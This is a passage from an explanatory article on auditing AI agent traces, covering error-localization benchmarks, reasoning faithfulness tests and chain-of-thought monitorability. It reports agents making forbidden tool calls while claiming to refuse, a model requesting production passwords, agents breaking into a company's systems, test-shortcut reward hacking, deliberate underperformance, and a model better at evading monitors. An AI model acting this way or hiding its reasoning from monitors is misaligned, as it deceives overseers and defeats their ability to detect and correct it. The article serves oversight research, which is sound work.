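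Newer methods do better. Sauron beat TRAIL's judge on all three of the benchmark's measures. On a different set of runs, *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) placed the critical error at the labelled step or up to three steps before it in 50.2% of cases, and within five steps on either side in 72.8%. The wider window may be enough for a person who reads the surrounding steps anyway, but it covers 11 steps, which is most of a short run.

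Scores from different papers often can't be compared. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) defines joint accuracy on TRAIL as the share of a judge's reported errors that match a label, while Sanayei and colleagues define it as the share of labelled errors that the judge finds. A judge that correctly reports one of a trace's five errors, and nothing else, scores 100% by the first definition and 20% by the second.

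The chance that a random guess is right also varies by benchmark. *RecordRoute* (2026) counts 38,140 candidate records for the 6,257 text failures in Who&When Pro, a larger successor, or about six per failure. TraceElephant, another benchmark, has 27 steps per failure. If every run had the average length, a random guess would be right 16% of the time on Who&When Pro and 4% on TraceElephant.

Position can be an even better guess than chance. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on their data. They propose to report the lift:

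L = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best rule based on position

If a method finds 70% of faults and the last-step rule finds 67%, the method improves on the rule by three percentage points. The rule did so well because most of the customer-service agents failed by giving up, and by convention those failures are labeled at the step where the agent gave up. Replaying the run could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures, so many failures may have no single faulty step. On those 66, the rule was close to chance.

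Planting errors avoids doubtful labels, since the researchers know which step they changed. *CatchBench* (2026) describes a collection of 12,326 runs made this way. But agents may not naturally make the errors that researchers plant.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

An auditor can also compare what an agent tells the user with what it does. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models with mock tools from regulated fields such as medicine and finance, using prompts that tried to persuade them to make forbidden calls. The study used code to check whether each call was forbidden and to search the final message for a refusal. A run counts as a GAP case if the model attempted at least one forbidden call but its final message contained a refusal and revealed no personal data.

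With a system prompt that stressed safety, 219 of about 4,500 such runs were GAP cases, and all six models had some. With a prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 attempted a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs where it refused in its message. Someone who monitored only the messages would have counted those 211 runs as safe.

The final message comes after all the tool calls, so the measure doesn't show that the model refused first. The model may have fetched patient records and then declined to pass them on. The fetch still breaks the rule, but an auditor should describe the run as access followed by refusal, not as a refusal that the agent ignored.

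Cartagena and Teixeira have a separate, exploratory signal, called RAD, for traces that state a risk and then make the forbidden call. Code searches the reasoning for ten patterns of risk language, but this misses a good deal. For example, none of the patterns matched in a run where Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised an attempt to manipulate it, decided to leave the matter to the tools' access controls, and requested four production passwords and keys.

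A broader keyword classifier labeled 222 of Claude's 254 unsafe runs as acknowledging a risk and going ahead. Its error rate is unknown. It gave the same label to 99% of unsafe legal runs, perhaps because words like "privilege" and "confidentiality" are ordinary legal vocabulary.

The main measure has errors too. When users asked only for permitted data, the code still flagged 3.8% of runs overall and 14.2% of DeepSeek V3.2's runs. Some of the flagged runs did overreach. In one, DeepSeek retrieved the setting the user wanted and then requested the entire configuration. Models can also look safe because they don't use tools. With a neutral prompt, Claude attempted no forbidden call in 80% of runs, but it made no calls at all in 74% of runs. Among runs with at least one call, only 11% to 24% had no forbidden calls, depending on the model.

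### Testing the reasoning before the agent acts

The checks so far look back at what happened. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Before You Commit*, audit the reasoning before the agent commits to an action. They call a step faithful if the available evidence supports it, which is a different matter from whether the step reflects what determined the action. If Γ is the support for step sₗ, given the task x, the earlier steps Hₗ and the evidence Eₗ, the share of unfaithful steps in a trace of length L is:

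U = (1/L) · (number of steps with Γ(sₗ | x, Hₗ, Eₗ) < 0.5)

SAVER has the model write four lines of reasoning under different instructions, such as to start from the evidence or from its assumptions. Software selects two that differ in structure. An auditing prompt is then used to check these for six kinds of fault, including circular reasoning, contradictions and unjustified inferences. For each fault, the audit output lists the step where it occurs and a condition that a repair must satisfy. The model edits only the faulty steps, and the cycle repeats up to ten times.

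In one example, a model has to find how many people an arena seats and guesses 3,700 from the size of similar arenas. The audit flags the guess, and the repaired reasoning uses the exact figure from a retrieved source.

On HotpotQA with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, SAVER left 9.1% of steps unsupported, compared with 27.4% for ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. Exact-match accuracy was also higher, at 43.7% against 38.3%. But accuracy was just as high when Yuan and colleagues removed the audit (43.8%) or the repairs (44.0%), so checking the reasoning made it better supported without making the answers more accurate.

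Even the improvement in support is hard to interpret, because the same auditing procedure guides the repairs and produces the score. If the procedure misses a kind of fault, SAVER won't repair it and the score won't reflect it. Human labels would give a fairer test. The experiments also cover only question answering with small models, so it's unclear whether the audit would prevent a harmful action.

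A developer who uses such a method should also store the reasoning from before the repairs, so an auditor can see how often the agent started from a guess.

### What an audit record needs besides tags

A tag gives only the type of a segment, so an auditor also needs identifiers and timestamps. Identifiers link each result to its call and each call to the agent that made it. Timestamps put events in order and can resolve relative dates such as "yesterday".

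The record should also include the agent's permissions at the time of each call, and whether the runtime ran the call or blocked it. When Cartagena and Teixeira had their software block forbidden calls, less personal data appeared in the models' answers, but the models attempted such calls about as often as before. A log of only successful calls would omit those attempts.

An auditor needs the exact inputs just as much, including the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the model version and its settings. In *Mind the GAP*, changing the system prompt alone moved the share of runs without a forbidden call by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model. Without the original prompt, an auditor can't tell whether the model or the developer's instructions are more to blame. The Hermes converter replaces the system message, so a trace from it wouldn't be enough.

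Finally, the record needs protection against alteration. A common method is a chain of hashes, which are short codes that a function H computes from data and that change if the data changes:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ)

Each code depends on the one before it, so if someone edits the Oslo result, every later code stops matching. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so the latest code should also be stored where neither the agent nor its operator can change it. The chain shows that nobody has edited the record since the runtime wrote it, but it doesn't show that the record was accurate when written.

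OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, covers some of these needs. It divides a run into spans, each representing one operation. Deshpande and colleagues recorded TRAIL's traces with OpenInference, an OpenTelemetry derivative that supports agents. One span printed in the paper has fields for an identifier, a timestamp, the operation's name, the model's name, its settings and its output. The settings field is empty, so an auditor can't assume that a trace contains the information it has fields for.

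A span can cover a whole model call, whose output may contain a thought, a plan and a tool call in one piece of text, so the auditor still needs tags or separate fields to separate them. Tags don't record when a call began or which model produced it. A developer who uses both spans and tags still has to add permissions and protection against alteration, which aren't among the fields in TRAIL's example.

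### When the provider withholds or summarises the reasoning

Some providers return only a summary of the model's reasoning, or none at all. The five checks on the weather trace mostly still work without the full reasoning, because they use the calls, the results, the answer and a plan that the model may write outside its reasoning. An auditor can find a forbidden call or a wrong total, for example.

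Without the agent's thoughts, an auditor can't compare them with the rest of the trace. Bouzenia and Pradel needed the thoughts to label thought-action pairs as misaligned, and Cartagena and Teixeira could compute RAD only for Claude and DeepSeek, the two models in their sample that exposed their reasoning. In the run where Claude requested passwords and keys, an auditor who saw only the calls couldn't tell whether it had noticed the manipulation. A developer might then train the model to recognise attacks, even though its written reasoning suggests that it had recognised this one and relied on someone else to stop it.

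A summary restores some of this, but it can also remove the evidence of a mistake. If the weather agent first misreads 4°C as 14°C and then corrects itself, the summary may give only the correct figure. Searching for particular words also becomes unreliable, because the summary doesn't keep the original wording. The record should therefore state whether the reasoning is complete, summarised or withheld. An empty think block, like those the Hermes converter inserts, doesn't show which of these applies.

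Withheld reasoning also complicates comparisons between models. OpenAI doesn't return o3-mini's raw reasoning, so TRACE's evaluators could judge only the thoughts the model wrote into the visible trace. Kim and colleagues attribute o3-mini's very low hallucination rate to deep reasoning that sticks to the evidence. They may be right, but the evaluators couldn't have counted any unsupported guesses in the hidden reasoning.

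## Does the text in the reasoning block account for what the agent did?

Even when a provider returns the full reasoning, an auditor has to decide how much of the agent's behaviour it explains. In the weather run, the last think block reads "17 − 4 = 13, so Lisbon was warmer", and the answer is "Lisbon, by 13 degrees". For the block to account for the answer, three links have to hold, and each can break on its own:

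| Link | Question | How it could break in the weather run |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning to conclusion | Does the stated conclusion follow from the stated reasoning? | The block reads "17 − 4 = 13, so Oslo was warmer" |
| Conclusion to action | Does the agent do what it concluded? | The block ends with Lisbon, but the answer is Oslo |
| Reasoning as cause | Did the reasoning bring about the action? | The model would have answered "Lisbon" whatever the block contained |

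An auditor can read the trace to check whether the conclusion follows from the reasoning and whether the action matches the conclusion. Bouzenia and Pradel counted mismatches between conclusion and action in software repair, such as an agent announcing one test and running another. Whether the reasoning caused the action is harder to establish, because that depends on what the model would have done with different reasoning, and finding out requires running the model again.

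### Poker agents that contradict a stated rule

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, tested agents that play Texas Hold'em poker, and measured separately whether their conclusions followed from their reasoning and whether their actions matched their conclusions. Poker suits this purpose because a program can work out a sensible action for each decision from two numbers. Equity is the player's estimated chance of winning the hand. Pot odds are the price of staying in, as a share of the pot once the player has paid:

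pot odds = call / (pot + call)

If the pot holds 50 chips and calling costs 10, the pot odds are 10/60, or 0.167. A player whose chance of winning is higher than that gains on average by calling.

Wang compared agents' conclusions with their actions by having them reason in free text, write a line labelled DECISION, and then give the action as JSON. One parser ignored the DECISION line, searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call", and took the last match as the conclusion. By this method, Claude Haiku 4.5's action contradicted its conclusion in 26.4% of decisions, compared with 0.7% when the conclusion was taken from the DECISION line.

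The free-text parser makes mistakes because players weigh several options. It would extract "call" from "I should raise, though a careful player might think it best to call". It also found no conclusion in about half of Haiku's responses.

The two Haiku figures appear to come from different runs, because Wang's error margin around 26.4% is consistent with about 200 decisions and the one around 0.7% with about 1,900. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gives a cleaner comparison because both of its figures are consistent with a single run of 441 decisions. Its mismatch rate still fell from 22.0% to 1.8%.

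A low rate of mismatches is unsurprising, because an agent that has just written "DECISION: call" only has to repeat one word to be consistent. The low rate means that a labelled conclusion predicts the action well, regardless of the quality of the reasoning above it.

To examine that reasoning, Wang had Haiku write four labelled lines before each action. In one case, they contained:

- **Equity:** 0.42
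- **Pot odds:** 0.167
- **Rule:** fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it is more than 0.05 above them, otherwise call
- **Decision:** call

The threshold for raising is 0.167 + 0.05 = 0.217. Equity of 0.42 is almost twice that, so the rule requires a raise. Haiku called anyway, citing the hand's "marginal strength against multiple opponents".

Haiku departed from the program's recommended action in 731 decisions, of which 653 had all four lines. In 33.4% of those 653, its numbers were reasonable but its decision contradicted the rule. In another 37.8%, its equity estimate was badly off, and the remaining 28.8% were close calls. The first group made up 11.3% of all 1,928 decisions that Wang could parse.

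Wang argues that the result doesn't depend on the program's recommendations, since it compares the agent's lines with one another. That is true of each contradiction, but the percentage does depend on the recommendations, because they determined which decisions counted as errors. If Haiku broke the rule but happened to pick the recommended action, the case wouldn't be in the 33.4%.

In 99.5% of the contradictions, Haiku was more cautious than the rule. Wang thinks the model could do the arithmetic but let hedging language override it. Part of this pattern depends on how often the rule required a raise, since any departure from a raise is cautious by definition. Instructing Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut contradictions from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, which supports Wang's explanation. The rule came from Wang's prompt, and Haiku only copied it out. Haiku's remark about marginal strength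 may reflect ordinary poker advice that conflicts with a crude rule.

The pattern also varied between models. Contradictions made up 8.4% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's errors, but 38% of its responses had no usable labels, often because the model ended its turn before writing them. Wang considers the gap between 8% and 33% too large for the missing labels to explain.

This is a single-author preprint about one game, and asking for labelled lines may change how an agent plays. It also tests only whether the agent's actions are consistent with what it wrote, which doesn't show that the writing caused them. The log would look the same if Haiku's choice to call had been fixed before it wrote 0.42.

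### Deleting, altering and padding the reasoning

A causal test changes the reasoning, holds everything else fixed and checks whether the action changes. Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 by cutting reasoning short, paraphrasing it and adding mistakes. Wang, Luo and colleagues ran such a test by hiding an agent's earlier reasoning. Its scores dropped, which shows that the text affected what it did.

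Deleting the reasoning also shortens the input and changes its format, and either change could affect the model. Padding avoids this by replacing the reasoning with the same number of meaningless tokens, so the tags stay in place and all later text keeps its position. The row of dots in Wei and colleagues' 2022 experiment served a similar purpose.

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, applied padding to driving models from the carmaker Li Auto. In one task, the car is in an underground car park. The model receives a camera image, describes the signs and arrows in a think block, and then writes a decision such as "turn right" in an answer block. The researchers measured the contribution of the reasoning as:

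c = log p(d | v, q, r) − log p(d | v, q, r̃)

Here d is the correct decision, v is the image, q is the instruction, r is the reasoning, and r̃ is padding of the same length as r. If c is zero, the content of the reasoning did not change the probability of the correct decision.

The same test on the weather agent could give different results for different parts of its answer. Suppose padding the last think block lowers the probability of "Lisbon" from 0.98 to 0.95, which gives a c of about 0.03. The model can still read both temperatures, so it hardly needs the block to pick a city. But the probability of "13" might fall from 0.97 to 0.40, a c of about 0.89, because the model did the subtraction in that block. The reasoning would then account for the number much better than for the city.

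Lin and colleagues found a similar contrast between tasks. In the car park, c averaged 1.81, which means that the reasoning typically made the correct decision about six times as probable. When the task was to plot a path to a target on an open road, c was only 0.09, an increase in probability of about 9%. Training also affected c, which was 0.31 in the car park for a model that had learned from a mixture of formats, half of them with the decision before the reasoning. This model's F1 score was almost the same as that of the model with a c of 1.81 (71.7% and 72.1%), so comparing the scores would not show an auditor that the second model depended far more on its reasoning.

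A think block full of padding is unlike anything in ordinary training data, so some of the effect may come from its unfamiliarity. Lin and colleagues measure the contribution of the image by replacing it with a black frame, and argue that any bias from the frame is the same in every condition and so doesn't affect comparisons. They don't make that argument for padding, and it may not hold there. The model with mixed training was trained partly on deciding without reasoning first, so a padded block might disrupt it less.

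The researchers also altered the reasoning. In one test, they replaced every think block with the same text, which ended with a decision to turn right. The F1 score fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. In another, they kept the model's description of the scene but swapped the direction words, so that "turn left" became "turn right". The score fell to 16.80%.

These large effects show that text in the think block can control the decision. Lin and colleagues also conclude that the model follows the reasoning instead of copying direction words, but their tests can't separate the two. In their published example, the swapped text still ends with an explicit decision, which the model could copy into its answer. The result may therefore reflect the step from conclusion to action more than the observations and analysis before it. A better test would change a sign in the description and remove the concluding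 line, which one of their formats already omits in the published example.

Text can also control a decision that the model could have made without it. A version of the same model trained with no written reasoning scored 73.49% in the car park, slightly more than the version that reasoned first. The best version, at 74.50%, wrote its decision first and its reasoning afterwards. Because the model generates text in order, that reasoning can't have influenced the decision, even though this version uses the same think and answer tags. Software that stores segments by tag name without their order would lose the record of which came first.

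The driving data are private, and the tasks are short and involve no tool calls. In a longer run, reasoning can also affect later actions. Yuan and colleagues point out that an agent reuses its reasoning in later steps and may write it to memory, so an unsupported guess can spread. A test that pads only the block just before one action would miss an effect that appears five steps later.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

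An older kind of test adds a hint to the question and checks whether the reasoning mentions it. For example, the question might say that a professor favours option B. If the model switches to B but its reasoning never mentions the hint, the reasoning has left out something that affected the answer. Turpin and colleagues found such omissions in 2023. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Anthropic in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged some types of hint as little as 25% of the time.

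*Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the test on 12 newer open-weight models. Claude Sonnet judged the models faithful in 69.7% of cases, while a pipeline that combined text patterns with another model judged them faithful in 82.6%. The two methods differed most, by 43 percentage points, on hints that appealed to the model's tendency to please the user. As with the poker agents, the result depends heavily on how researchers extract it. If a model writes "the professor suggests B, but I'll work it out myself" and then chooses B, judges could reasonably disagree about whether it acknowledged the influence.

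The same study found that where an auditor looks can matter even more. In gpt-oss-120b, keywords related to the hint appeared in 93.0% of reasoning traces but in none of the answers. Keyword matching is a rough measure, as the paper acknowledges, but the gap suggests that an auditor who reads only the answers would miss nearly all of these influences.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserts text directly into the model's think block to influence its response. In one example, the text tells the model to leave Einstein out and gives a reason, either a mild one or a hatred of humans. The researchers then test whether the model discloses that reason and conclude, as the title says, that models won't. So an auditor shouldn't treat an agent's later explanation of its behaviour as a substitute for the trace.

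Hint tests cover only influences that researchers planted. A model that mentions the professor may still leave out other things that affected its choice.

### Detection from imperfect reasoning

Reasoning can be useful to a monitor even if it doesn't fully explain an action. Faithfulness, which concerns whether the text reflects what determined the action, is therefore distinct from monitorability, which concerns what an observer can predict or detect from the text. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) adopts Guan and colleagues' definition of monitorability as "a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions".

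If a programming agent writes, "The test only checks the first value, so I'll return that," a monitor can flag the shortcut whether or not that sentence caused the agent to take it. Reasoning could also be faithful but hard to monitor, for example if a model described its calculation accurately in notes too terse for any monitor to follow.

*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes the tests that Guan and colleagues developed. A separate model, the monitor, reads the reasoning and some context, but not the final answer, and predicts something about the agent's behaviour. In some tests, researchers run each question with and without an outside influence, such as an answer hint, to see whether it changes the behaviour. The monitor must then recognise that influence from the reasoning. In other tests, the monitor predicts a property of the outcome or the process that led to it.

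Reasoning text can help reviewers find misbehaviour even when it is an imperfect account of what the agent did. Suppose 100 of 100,000 runs involve misbehaviour, and a monitor flags the reasoning in 40% of those and 1% of the rest. Someone who reviews the 1,039 flagged runs, 40 bad and 999 good, reads about 1% of the total and finds 40% of the misbehaviour. The other 60 bad runs are among the 98,961 that were not flagged. An incriminating passage is therefore a good reason to investigate, but not finding one is only weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

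According to Blockchain News, research from 2025 found that monitoring the reasoning detected 95% of misbehaviour, while monitoring only final outputs detected 60%. These figures are second-hand and come from older models, so they're a poor guide to what a monitor would catch today.

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system that combines detectors of internal activity with models that read the agent's reasoning and tool use. When a model reached the live internet during training in September 2026, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

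OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity of agents that had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July. In the replay, the new system raised an alert more than 30 hours before the break-in. Its developers already knew about that incident, so the September case is the stronger evidence. Neither case shows how much the reasoning text helped, because the tool calls or internal activity might have been enough on their own.

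*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* argues that monitoring can fail even on tasks that a model can't do without writing its reasoning down. It distinguishes between levels of necessity and between the properties a monitor might be used to predict. For example, if a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities, the wrong answers are harmless in themselves, so the monitor has to detect why the model gave them. The reasoning that the model needs for the task may not reveal that.

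*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists, in order, five conditions that must all hold for monitoring to work, and proposes that developers publish an indicator for each. When several indicators point to a problem, the earliest broken condition shows where monitoring first failed. Developers could choose their own tests, which would let the methods improve but may make companies harder to compare.

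### OpenAI's statements about GPT-6 Astra

In early 2026, the evidence on monitorability was fairly reassuring. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, published in March, describes tests that asked models to follow instructions about their reasoning, such as answering a genetics question without writing "chromosome". GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded only 0.3% of the time when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. A model that can't shape its reasoning on request will probably struggle to hide anything in it.

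That changed within six months. Forkast gives control rates of 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September. These figures may not have been measured at the same reasoning length as the March result. Greater control also doesn't necessarily lower monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared control and monitorability across 12 models and found that the relationship depended on the instruction and the test.

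However, OpenAI did measure a decline in monitorability. Its *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is less monitorable than Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card as saying that the decline also appears in the standard tests, which give the model no reason to avoid monitoring. In tests that pushed the models to avoid detection, OpenAI found that Astra sometimes succeeded. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's later finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better at avoiding detection in some tests.

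Shorter reasoning could explain part of the decline, but is unlikely to explain all of it. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), which ran the same tests on two Google models, notes that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor. But The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as reporting lower monitorability for Astra than for Sol "across most output token lengths".

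Astra's architecture may also make its reasoning less legible. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes a looped design, which critics fear could move more of the computation out of readable text. Forkast presents this design as the reason Astra's reasoning is less legible. The experts Fortune interviewed drew more cautious conclusions about Astra and worried mainly that other companies would copy the technique and take it further.

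OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. This may well reflect a real improvement. But if the monitor that raised the flags relied partly on the reasoning, a model that writes less incriminating text would receive fewer flags for the same behaviour. The drop in flags would be stronger evidence of better behaviour if the flags were based on actions alone.

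A similar caution applies to reasoning about grading. In a clarification to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI stresses that its measure of how often Astra considers how it will be graded or monitored covers only what the model writes down. OpenAI also warns that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought. Its newest account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), defines monitorability by what a monitor can detect from both reasoning and actions. This definition suits tool-using agents because the runtime records every call, whether or not the model explains it.

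### Rewards that change the text

Training can make the reasoning weaker evidence of what the agent did if it rewards how the reasoning looks. Suppose two attempts at a programming task take the same forbidden shortcut and pass the tests, so each gets a reward of 1. Only one mentions the shortcut in its reasoning, and a grader that reads the reasoning deducts 0.5 from that attempt. Its reward is now 0.5 and the other's is still 1, so their GRPO advantages are −1 and 1. Training then makes the attempt that doesn't mention the shortcut more probable, but it doesn't discourage the shortcut itself, because both attempts took it.

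This can make a monitor much less effective. If training cut the share of bad runs with incriminating text from 40% to 2%, the monitor in the earlier example would catch two bad runs instead of 40, while still flagging 999 good ones.

Not every reward for reasoning creates this pressure. The format reward of Wu and colleagues requires a complete think block but does not score its contents. Rewards for the contents, such as those of Xu and colleagues, can make figures in the reasoning more accurate, but they can also teach the model which kinds of statement score well. Rewriting the traces used for fine-tuning can have a similar effect without any reward.

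*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) provides evidence that training can do this damage. It finds that reasoning becomes harder to monitor when the reward is misspecified, meaning that it reinforces something other than what the developers wanted. The paper lists this separately from training against a monitor, which Baker and colleagues studied in 2025, and from accidentally letting graders see the reasoning. It also cites the risk that habits a model learns from rewards on its output can carry over to its reasoning, since the same model writes both. Hiding the reasoning from graders wouldn't remove that risk.

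The best evidence on the other side comes from an accident at OpenAI. The company's policy is not to penalise misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning, but it discovered that graders had seen some reasoning while released models were being trained. OpenAI reports that it fixed the affected rewards and found no clear evidence of reduced monitorability, in an announcement reproduced in CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

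Guan and colleagues also tracked monitorability during the training of two large OpenAI models. They found no material decline in monitorability on average, but it fell on some tasks where the models began to write less.

These findings are compatible with the evidence of damage. The accidental grading was limited, so it shows only that a small amount of pressure may do little harm. Strong pressure could still be harmful. An average can also hide a decline on tasks that need little reasoning. OpenAI's safety overview gives no cause for Astra's decline, so that decline doesn't establish whether pressure does harm.

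An outside assessment may help answer this question. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes an agreement for a team from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, to work inside OpenAI for four months. The team will examine whether training encouraged models to work covertly against their developers, and whether the reasoning behind such behaviour would be detectable. Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but cannot request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable.
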